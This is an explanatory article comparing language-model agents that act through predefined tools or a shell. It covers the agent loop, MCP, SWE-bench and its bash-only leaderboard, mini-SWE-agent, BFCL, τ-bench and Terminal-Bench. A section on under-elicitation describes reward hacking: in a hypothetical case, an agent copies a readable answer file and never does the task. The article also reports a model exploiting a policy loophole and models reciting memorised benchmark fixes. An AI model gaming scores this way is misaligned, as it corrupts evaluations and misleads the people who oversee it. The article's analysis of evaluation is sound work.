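# Evaluating and training language-model agents with restricted tools or a full shell

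## How agents act: predefined tools, code and the shell

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent can read a file, query a database or repair a program only through an interface that a developer has built.

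Such interfaces range from a short list of predefined tools to a shell. Predefined tools are named functions, supplied by the developer, with fixed, typed arguments. For example, a function `search_file` takes the path of a file and a word to look for. A shell, most commonly Bash, is a program that runs text commands and can chain them. Some agents, including the deliberately small mini-SWE-agent, are bash-only, meaning they can act only through the shell.

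Experiments on this choice, most of them from 2025 and 2026, address three questions. Which tasks can a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) include if every task must be solvable with the permitted actions? What does a model learn from training with each interface, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts? What does a score mean if an agent can fail because of a clumsy interface as well as a lack of ability?

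### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the past week's log files on a server, count the errors in each and list the five files with the most errors. A log file is a text file in which a program records events, usually one per line. In this example, there are 40 files from that week, and each line that records an error contains the word ERROR.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, handles a request. A program around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers that each stand for a piece of text. It generates more tokens, which are converted back into text to form its response. If the response requests an action, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries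 the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another action. The full record of one attempt, including all actions and their results, is called a trajectory.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the program around the model. It offers the model actions, runs the ones the model chooses and returns the results. Testing an agent therefore means testing [the harness and the model together], as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions.

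In Codex, the prompt for each query includes the whole history so far, so it grows with every action. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one query, limits this growth. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and use up the window. When the history becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one.

Testers also need to keep the agent from doing damage and start every attempt from the same state, so they usually run it in a container, an isolated and reproducible virtual computer. For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built containers for 1,530 tasks derived from recordings of software developers at work. Each task description gives the end state the agent must reach and the file in which the result must appear, but not the steps to take. A verifier, here a set of automatic tests, then inspects the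 container. For the log task, it might check that `/app/result.txt` names the right five logs in the right order. Verifiers can also be faulty, so Chu and colleagues kept a set of tests only if it accepted a known solution and rejected both an untouched container and solutions they had cut short.

### Predefined tools

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state s, which in the log task is everything on the server. The agent never sees all of s. It receives an observation o = O(s), such as the output of its last action, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The action space is the set of actions the agent may take at a step. Zhang and colleagues divide it into plain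 text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and actions that fetch information or alter the environment. Interfaces differ in which actions of this second kind they allow.

With predefined tools that part has a simple form. Let F be the tool catalogue, the full set of functions that the agent has, and let X(f) be the set of valid arguments for a function f. The possible actions are the pairs

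A(tools) = {(f, x) : f ∈ F and x ∈ X(f)}.

This set can be infinite because a search word may be any string, but the number of operations and what each one does are fixed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside systems, follows this definition almost literally. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification, a tool consists of a unique name, a description and an input schema, and a call consists of a name and arguments (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A call to an unknown tool returns an error. A call with a bad argument, such as a departure date in the past, also returns an error, but in this case the message explains the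 problem so that the model can correct the call.

Predefined tools let an administrator control which actions an agent can take. Since the July 2026 version, an MCP request sent over the web carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can permit or refuse the request without reading the rest. An administrator can let an agent search files but not delete them by allowing one tool name and blocking the other. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) list safety through restricted scope as the main advantage of predefined calls. They list two drawbacks, the friction of fitting every request into a schema and the lack of memory between calls. MCP has the second drawback, so a server that keeps a shopping cart for an agent has to return an identifier when it creates the cart, and the model has to copy that identifier into every later call.

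For the log task, suppose the catalogue has two functions. `list_files` returns the files in a directory that changed within a given number of days, and `search_file` returns the lines of one file that contain a given word. The agent lists the files once and searches each of the 40, which makes 41 calls. It has no function for counting or sorting, so the model must count the returned lines itself, or use a total if the tool prints one, and then rank the 40 counts in its own text.

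Repeated calls also add to the amount the model has to read. If the agent makes them one at a time and every result stays in the prompt, the model reads the first result 41 times, the second 40 times and so on, for a total of 861 readings. At 500 tokens per result, that comes to about 430,000 tokens. Providers reduce the computation by caching, which reuses earlier work for the part of a prompt that has not changed. Bolin writes that successful caching makes the work of sampling the model grow linearly instead of quadratically. Some harnesses accept several calls in one response, so the agent could send the 40 searches together, but the model would still have to write 41 calls and read 41 results.

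### The shell

With a shell, an action is any string of characters. If Σ is the set of available characters and Σ* the set of all finite strings over it, then

A(shell) = Σ*.

Most of these strings are nonsense, and the shell returns an error message. The rest are programs. Codex's tool list includes the shell as one function among others, named `shell`, whose `command` argument holds whatever the model writes. Formally, then, a shell is a tool catalogue with a single entry. But `search_file` uses its argument as data for one operation, while the shell executes its argument as a program.

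Several terms in this area overlap, and Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, separate them. The terminal is the channel for text input and output. The shell interprets the commands. A command-line tool is a program that a user or an agent starts through the shell, and the runtime supplies the files, processes and permissions on which commands act. In these terms the following line is a single action that starts four command-line tools:

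```
find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime -7 -exec grep -Hc ERROR {} + | sort -t: -k2,2nr | head -n 5
```

The program `find` selects the log files that changed in the past seven days and passes them to `grep`, which prints each file's name and the number of lines in it that contain ERROR. The vertical bar is a pipe, which connects the output of one command to the input of the next (GNU, *Pipelines*, Bash manual). The first pipe sends the 40 counts to `sort`, which puts the largest first, and the second sends the sorted list to `head`, which keeps the first five lines. Only those five lines return to the model. The command sorts correctly only if no file name contains a colon, because `sort` uses the colon to find the count.

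This kind of action is a composed command, a single shell action that joins several operations with pipes, loops, conditions or embedded scripts. The formalism of Zhang and colleagues already covers it, because it allows one action to stand for a sequence of more primitive ones. The agent loses the chance to inspect intermediate results and change course, as it could after each of 41 separate calls, so it must write any checks into the command in advance.

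The shell supports such checks through exit codes. Every command finishes with a number, and according to GNU's *Exit Status*, zero means success and anything else means failure; 127, for example, means the shell did not find the command. A script can branch on this number. By default, however, a pipeline reports only the exit code of its last command. Suppose the agent lacks permission to open one of the log directories. `find` prints an error message and continues with the others, `sort` and `head` process an incomplete list, and the pipeline reports success. If the harness shows the error message, the model may notice the mistake. If the harness passes on only the regular output and the exit code, the model sees five plausible lines and no sign that the list was incomplete.

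Bash's `pipefail` option makes a pipeline fail when any of its commands fails. It would expose this error but create another, because `grep` also returns a non-zero code when it finds no match. The command would then appear to have failed on a server with no errors in its logs.

Codex starts a new process for each shell command, so variables are lost between commands, but files written to disk remain. The agent could save the 40 counts to a file and sort them later. It could also write a script, which is a file of commands, test it on one log, correct it and run it on all 40. If half of the logs mark failures with ERROR and half with a numeric code, a short Python script can handle both.

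A shell also lets an agent delete the logs. A list of permitted tool names is little use as a safeguard, because every shell command is a call to the same tool. Developers instead run the agent's commands in a container or a sandbox (a set of operating-system restrictions), which determines which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

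### Between the two ends

The log task does not need a shell, and a purpose-built tool would serve this user at least as well in every way that matters to them. A developer could write a tool `top_error_files(directory, days, word, n)`, and an agent could then finish the task in one call. The call would probably be more reliable than the pipeline, because the developer could test the tool on file names with colons and make it report unreadable directories. It would also be easier to permit, because the tool cannot change anything.

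But a predefined tool only helps with tasks that its designer foresaw. If the user next asks at which hour most of the errors occurred, or wants to leave out those from the nightly backup, `top_error_files` doesn't help and the agent has to go back to reading lines. With a shell, the model writes a different command. The shell's advantage therefore depends on how many requests no designer anticipated. There may be many in work on computers, since the tasks of Chu and colleagues use 1,280 distinct commands, each with its own options. A customer-service desk that only issues refunds and changes bookings is much easier to cover with a catalogue of tools.

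Programmatic tool calling lies between a tool catalogue and a shell. The model writes a program, but the program can act on the outside world only by calling tools from a fixed catalogue. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a version in which the program is Python code that runs in a container, with each tool available as a function. When the code calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's system has executed the call and returned the result. Only the final output, not the intermediate results, enters the model's context. In Anthropic's example, one script checks 20 employees' expenses against their budgets, replacing 20 separate rounds through the model.

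For the log task, such a script would call `list_files` once and `search_file` 40 times in a loop, count and sort the results in Python, and print five lines. The tools would still run 41 times, but the model would act only once. The script can do any computation on the data, but it can act only through the catalogue's functions, so it cannot delete a log unless one of them allows that. This approach saves nothing when the model has to read each result before choosing the next call. On a customer-service benchmark of that kind, Anthropic found that scores did not change and cost rose by about 8 percent.

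| Interface for the log task | Actions by the model | What returns to the model | What a developer had to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_files` and `search_file` | 41 | The file list and the matching lines of 40 files | That agents would list and search files |
| `top_error_files` | 1 | Five lines | This exact task |
| Programmatic tool calling | 1 program, with 41 tool calls inside it | Five lines | That agents would list and search files |
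| Shell | 1 composed command | Five lines | Nothing about the task |

MCP is harder to place, because it standardises how tools reach a model but not what they do. Every action is still a name with arguments, which puts MCP near the catalogue end. But an agent can use many servers at once, and a server may change its list of tools over time, so the catalogue doesn't have to come from a single designer. A single tool can also be broad enough to give the agent some of a shell's flexibility for one type of data. The MCP specification includes the example of `execute_sql`, a function that takes any query in the database language SQL. If the log entries were in a database, one query could count the errors, sort the counts and return the top five.

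### Capability and tool architecture

These interfaces differ in capability and in tool architecture, which are easy to confuse. Capability is the range of results an agent can reach at all. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) uses the term tool architecture for how a harness divides up given capabilities and presents them to the model. An agent with only `list_files` and `search_file` lacks the capability to restart a crashed server, however skilled it is. Adding `search_file` to an agent that already has a shell changes the architecture but adds no capability, since the agent can already search files with `grep`.

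In practice, capability and architecture tend to change together. Xu and colleagues give the example of semantic search, a tool that finds relevant code from a description in ordinary language. Such tools usually add a new capability by relying on a precomputed index, and they also change the architecture by replacing exact search patterns with plain sentences. If an agent does better with the tool, we can't tell from the improvement alone which change was responsible.

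Two harnesses that let an agent reach exactly the same end states, and so give it equal capability, can still produce different behaviour. The probability that the model assigns to each action depends on everything in its prompt, including the tool descriptions, so its choices will differ if the harnesses present different text. For example, a tool named `search_file` makes searching a likely next step, whereas with a bare shell the model has to come up with that step itself and get the syntax right.

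A longer sequence of calls also gives the model more chances to fail. Suppose that a model makes each of the 41 calls correctly with probability 0.99, and that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. It then completes the log task with probability 0.99^41, or about 66 percent. A composed command is harder to write than any single call, but if the model gets it right nine times in ten, the shell is more reliable. For a weaker model that gets the pipeline right only half of the time, the list-and-search tools are more reliable. Real agents can often notice an error and retry, which helps with both approaches, so the comparison has to be tested empirically.

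Models have also been trained on a great deal of program code, and Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that this is partly why code suits them as a form of action. When a company has just invented a tool, the model has only its description to work from.

Xu and colleagues compared six architectures while holding capability roughly constant. Agents solved a similar share of bug-fixing tasks with each architecture, but differed in how reliably they repeated a success and in how many steps and tokens they used. An average success rate can hide such differences. Pass^k measures repeatability as the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts, which has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row.

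### Under-elicitation and reward hacking

Both predefined tools and a shell can cause under-elicitation, where a model scores below what it could do because of the interface or prompt used to test it. If a harness stops every attempt after 30 steps, any agent that handles the log task by single calls would fail, although the same model might finish with one shell command. Conversely, a model that chooses the right actions but makes mistakes with quotation marks in bash would look less able in a bash-only test than in a test with typed arguments.

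Unclear instructions can also make an agent fail a task even though it did the work. Anthropic's guide reports an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell tasks, which found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for the script in one particular place. The guide advises testers to suspect the task first when a strong model fails every one of many attempts.

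A defect that affects only some models is harder to spot. Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, describes a case in which Buleandra, an engineer on Anthropic's Applied AI team, found a newer model scoring well above an older one. The trajectories showed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gap disappeared.

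Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task. Suppose the test for the log task compares `/app/result.txt` with a list of correct answers stored in a readable folder of the same container. An agent with a shell could find and copy the list without opening any logs, but an agent with only `list_files` and `search_file`, both confined to the log directory, could not reach it. The checks that Chu and colleagues ran on their tests would not detect the copying, because a copied answer is complete and correct. Copying produces a wrong score, and rewarding it in training also makes the agent more likely to copy again.

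If under-elicitation were the only source of error, every score would be a lower bound on ability, and a tester could run the model through several interfaces and keep the best result. But reward hacking can inflate a score, so the best result may come from the interface that is easiest to exploit. Restricting the agent to predefined tools reduces the opportunities for reward hacking but does not eliminate them, and it can be hard to say which unexpected solutions count as reward hacking. On τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers through predefined tools, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's written policy while booking a flight. The benchmark counted the attempt as a failure, although Anthropic considered the result better for the customer than the benchmark's reference solution.

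## SWE-bench and the move to a bash-only agent

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for software agents. In 2024 its developers built a set of commands designed for language models. In 2025 largely the same group released an agent that has only bash, which they now use to compare models.

### The benchmark

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where developers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers respond with proposed code changes called pull requests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

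For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The projects average about 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changes about 33. A patch counts as correct if it passes both the tests that the human fix made pass and the tests that already passed. The model never sees these tests. In one task, the function `kernS` of a mathematics library crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test calls the function with that input and checks the answer.

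In the first tests by Jimenez and colleagues, a search program picked some files and the model wrote a patch in a single response, without acting as an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

Some tasks were unfair. For example, one hidden test required a warning in an exact wording that the issue never mentioned. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded the 68.3 percent in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

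### Commands designed for models

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that software designed for people, including the Linux shell, suits language models badly. Many shell commands have dozens of options, and models can more easily use commands with only a few. A person can skim a long list of search results, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can lower its performance. Editing several lines from the shell is also awkward, because an agent must either rewrite the whole file or use a program such as `sed`, which gives no immediate feedback about what it changed. Models also had trouble recovering from their own mistakes, such as an edit that left a bracket unclosed.

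SWE-agent's commands address each of these problems. `search_dir` and `search_file` return results only if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise suggest a narrower query. `open` shows 100 lines of a file with line numbers, and the agent can scroll or jump to a line. `edit` replaces a given range of lines with new text, then displays the result. If the new code contains a serious syntax error, the harness discards the edit and shows the agent the error. The harness also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each to save space in the prompt.

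SWE-agent still let the model run ordinary shell commands, so it mainly changed the tool architecture and added little capability. To measure the effect of this change, Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier tasks. They tested the full interface, versions with parts removed or changed, and a plain shell. In most configurations, the prompt included a demonstration, an example of a solved task.

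| Interface for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with demonstration | 11.0% |
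| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% |

The paper's introduction gives SWE-agent's advantage over a shell-only agent as 10.7 percentage points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a demonstration. The advantage is 7.0 points when both have one and 9.0 when neither does. Both gaps are still large for a change that leaves the model untouched. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since a score of 18 percent on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

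Of the special commands, `edit` mattered most. Without it, the others did no better than a plain shell. A badly designed tool could also hurt performance. The model did better with no search commands than with a search tool that showed one result at a time, a layout borrowed from editors made for people. With that tool, it often paged through every match until it reached its spending or context limit.

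### mini-SWE-agent

In July 2025 the group released mini-SWE-agent, which solved 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The project's description, *Nano SWE Agent*, explains that the group changed course because models had become more capable and a useful agent no longer needed much of the special interface. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to the model and the environment.

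Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, prints a complete trajectory from the first version. The task concerns the Collatz conjecture, which says that a sequence always reaches 1 if one halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1. The agent has to test this and find the starting number up to one million with the longest sequence. Each step of the loop works as follows:

1. The harness checks that the attempt is within its limits on cost and number of steps, then sends the model all messages so far.
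2. The model replies with a short explanation and one block of bash code. In the third step of Gulati's example, this block writes a Python script to a file and runs it.
3. The harness extracts the code. If the reply doesn't contain exactly one block, the harness returns an error message and the model tries again.
4. The harness runs the code in a new process and waits for it to finish, up to a time limit.
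5. The harness adds the exit code and the output to the messages, and the next step begins.

In the example, the output gave 837,799 as the starting number, with a sequence of 525 numbers. The model then ended the attempt with a command that prints a fixed phrase the harness recognises as a submission. The whole task took four actions.

Like Codex, mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a new process, so shell variables are lost between actions. In mini-SWE-agent, the current folder also resets. If the agent from the log example runs `cd /var/log/app` and then `grep -c ERROR *.log` as a separate action, the second command searches the wrong folder. The agent has to join the two with `&&` in a single action and set any variables again each time. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, some models, such as Claude, do this without instructions. An interactive debugger is harder to use because it can't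 simply stay open between actions.

In exchange, the harness avoids several problems of a shell session that stays open. After sending a command to an open session, a harness has to detect when the output is complete, and the developers tried several ways of doing this and found them all unreliable. A bad command can also kill an open session, and interrupting a command can garble the output of later ones. A separate process ends by itself and returns an exit code. Using separate processes also makes it easy to run commands in a container, because the developer only has to replace the function that starts a process on the local machine with one that starts it in the container.

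The history is linear, meaning the harness only adds to it, so the saved trajectory is exactly what the model saw. This helps with debugging and with training on past attempts. But the prompt gets longer than in SWE-agent, which shortened old outputs. Keeping the full history lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by three points in the 2024 experiment, although later models may handle long prompts better.

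### The bash-only leaderboard

SWE-bench's full leaderboard ranks whole systems, including some that make several attempts at a task and review the results, so a high rank may come from the model or from the software around it (the harness). OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved between 2.7 and 28.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite tasks, depending on the harness. To compare the models themselves, the SWE-bench team added a leaderboard on which every model attempts the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks through mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench site now shows this leaderboard by default for Verified.

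In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran the benchmark on then-current models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, found this notable because AI companies usually report their own scores. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above its successor, Opus 4.6, and Chinese models took half of the top ten places, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The ranking omits OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and predates the leading models of late 2026.

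Verified still separates weak models from strong ones, but it no longer separates the leading models well. Five models from four companies score between 80.2 and 80.9 percent in *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores from There's AI For That. The companies reported these scores themselves, using various harnesses. The top and bottom of the five are three or four tasks apart, while a score of 80 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, or nine tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 is well ahead of these five at 87.6 percent, but it is hard to know what a lead at that level means.

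Many of the remaining tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

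If no model could solve any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. Opus 4.7 scored higher, so it must have passed at least 20 of them. A model might guess what a faulty test requires, or it might remember the solution, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns for each, and all three reproduced details of some original fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited the issue and the exact change. OpenAI has stopped reporting Verified scores and recommends SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which it found less evidence that models remembered the fixes. The research group Epoch AI still runs Verified but labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

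A shared harness gives every model the same interface, but some models may still have seen more of the answers in training, and a shell may still let an agent find a fix in the project's leaked history.

### An agent that writes its own tools

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent and lets the model add tools while it works. The loop stays the same, but the first prompt explains that the agent may write scripts to use as tools, and after each command the harness prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. These prompts add no capability, since a model with a shell can already write scripts.

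Many of the resulting tools resemble those of SWE-agent. One search script skips irrelevant folders and shows at most 20 matches. An editing script prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace, whereas `sed` would report success and change nothing. Other tools suit a single task, such as a script that displays library records stored in a binary format, which a designer of general tools would be unlikely to think of.

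On the 500 Verified tasks, all four models that Xia and colleagues tested did better than with mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | +3.2 |

It is less clear that the tools caused the gains. On 50 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62 percent with mini-SWE-agent, 64 percent when only the first prompt mentioned tools, and 76 percent with the question after every step. Between the last two conditions, the number of tools it wrote rose only from 2.9 to 3.3 per task. The question may have led to better tools, or stopping to think after each step may itself help. Separating the two would require a version that asks the model to reflect but doesn't mention tools.

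The smallest model, GPT-5-nano, solved 22 of the 50 tasks with mini-SWE-agent but only 7 with Live-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

### Does a minimal harness measure the model itself?

The mini-SWE-agent project describes its agent as a way to focus on the model instead of the harness. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran the benchmark with SWE-agent's commands in 2025. It later used a bash-only harness for the same reason, to make the results depend more on the model.

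One can write the score of a model m in a harness h as

s(m, h) = a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h),

where a is the model's general ability, b is how much the harness helps every model, and c is how well this model and this harness fit together. Using one harness for all models makes b the same for everyone, so it drops out of the comparison. But c remains. If c varies little between models, any reasonable harness will rank them in the same order, and bash is a good choice because it is simple. If c varies a lot, the ranking partly shows which models are used to bash.

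Xia and colleagues' results give some support to each view. The four models in the table gained similar amounts from the new harness and stayed in the same order, so c hardly mattered for them, but it mattered a great deal for GPT-5-nano. Both harnesses rely on bash, so we can't tell from this comparison how much worse a model performs if its developer trained it mainly with other tools.

Some results suggest that limiting an agent to bash can lower its score significantly. Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)*, a collection of results, lists GPT-5 at 65 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 71.8 percent in OpenHands, which has more tools. The two runs may have differed in other settings, such as how long the model could reason. Vals AI observed that models with high scores on Verified tend to be good at using bash. In *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half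 the steps*, Bloop, which develops a coding agent, attributes the small benefit Claude got from custom tools partly to Anthropic training it to use bash. Some models fail when they have no predefined tools.

As a compromise, Epoch AI gives every model bash, an editing tool in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style, because many developers use these tools and they have changed little over several generations of models. This is fairer to models trained to use one of the editing tools, but it may favour Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over others.

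A minimal harness also involves choices unrelated to tools. In the 2024 experiment, adding one demonstration to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's plain-shell score from 7.3 to 11.0 percent. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where possible. Version 2 uses the models' tool-calling feature and leaves the temperature at its default. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

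A bash-only score is best read as a measure of how well a model repairs software through bash, with a particular prompt and particular limits. It is useful to someone who plans to use the model this way, and it allows a fairer comparison between models than scores from companies' own harnesses. It may underestimate the ability of a model whose developer trained it with different tools.

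## Terminal-Bench and function-calling benchmarks: which tasks each can set

Every SWE-bench task requires a patch to a Python project. Other benchmarks cover a wider range of work, limited by the interface agents use. If agents have only predefined tools, designers can include only tasks that those tools can complete, but they know in advance every operation an agent might perform. With a shell, designers can include almost any work that people do by typing commands, but they have much less control over what agents do.

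### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can turn a request in ordinary language into correct function calls. Experts selected some of the functions and requests, and users contributed others.

Each item comes with the functions the model may call. *BFCL*, a page on the British government's implementation of the benchmark, gives an example in which a user has a die that lands on six 60 percent of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has the function `calc_binomial_probability`, whose arguments are the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The right call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The function calculates the answer, about 0.13 percent, so the model doesn't have to.

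A program usually scores a call by parsing it into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, and comparing the function name and arguments with a reference. This doesn't require running the function, so the method scales to thousands of functions. *MAVEN* (2026) objects that such a comparison may miss whether a call has the right meaning. For example, if the reference gives a city as "New York", a scorer without a list of alternatives would reject "NYC", although a real service might accept both.

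In September 2024 Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, added tasks with several turns of conversation. That version had 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn items, according to *LoopTool* (2025). In the multi-turn items, the agent works in simulated systems. *RC-GRPO* (2026) lists a ticket desk, a social network and a file system with functions such as `ls`, `grep`, `find` and `mv`. These functions share names with shell commands, but the agent can't join them with a pipe or put them in a script.

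After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the simulated system with the state it should be in. It also compares the agent's results with those of a minimal correct sequence of calls. The second check is necessary because some requests are only for information, and an agent that ignored one would still leave the system in the right state.

Some function-calling items test whether the model recognises that it can't fulfil a request, either because no available function is relevant or because the designers have withheld a function or argument that the task needs. Such items are hard to set in a shell. If the designers remove a program from the container, they can't be sure that the task is impossible, because the agent may reinstall the program or write a replacement.

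The current version, BFCL V4, also tests web search and memory. According to EvalScope, a testing toolkit, these agentic tasks make up 40 percent of the overall score and multi-turn tasks make up 30 percent. Two groups of single-turn calls and a test of declining irrelevant functions make up 10 percent each. The overall score can hide large differences between categories. LLM Reference reports that the model GLM-4.6 scored 72.4 percent overall, but 87.6 percent on one group of single-turn calls, 68.0 percent on multi-turn tasks, and 55.7 percent on memory.

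Most of these tests are cheap and easy to repeat. *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses, because the scoring is deterministic and doesn't need a language model as a judge. The web search category is an exception, because Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* instructs testers to connect it to a commercial search service, whose results can change from day to day.

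### τ-bench

In BFCL, the user's messages are written in advance. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer who reveals information during the conversation. The agent works for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and a small set of tools. The shop has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The airline has 50 tasks and 13 tools, six of which can do so.

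The tools enforce some rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy. For example, the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The designers can therefore choose which rules the agent has to remember and apply.

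In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The simulated customer has hidden instructions to ask how much each option would save and to prefer the one that saves more. The agent has to look up the order and the alternative products, then report that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It should then return the bottle and leave the other items alone.

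The score is r = r(action) × r(output), where each factor is 0 or 1. r(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that processes the return correctly but mentions only one of the amounts scores zero.

Comparing whole databases works because the agent has few tools and each call has a fixed effect. Two agents that make the same decision leave identical databases, even if they talked to the customer differently. An agent with a shell might also leave behind scripts, temporary files or installed programs, so an exact comparison of the whole system would reject many correct solutions.

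The customer's instructions must also lead to a single outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities. Even so, an agent could score 1 without following the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking for the required confirmation.

Because the database and the customer's instructions are the same on every run, repeated attempts show how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

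pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. For an agent with six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 percent.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. A 61 percent chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of only about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only rarely.

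The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. The setup resembles technical support, where the agent may have to talk a customer through a repair. *MAVEN* notes that the added complexity makes it harder to tell what caused a failure.

### How a Terminal-Bench task works

Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks for agents in a terminal. They included configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security flaws. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task:

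- an instruction in ordinary language that describes the goal
- a container with the files and programs that the agent starts with
- a reference solution, which shows that the task is solvable
- a verifier

The verifier checks only the outcome, such as whether a server is running or a file contains the right numbers. *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that what the agent says about its own work does not affect the score.

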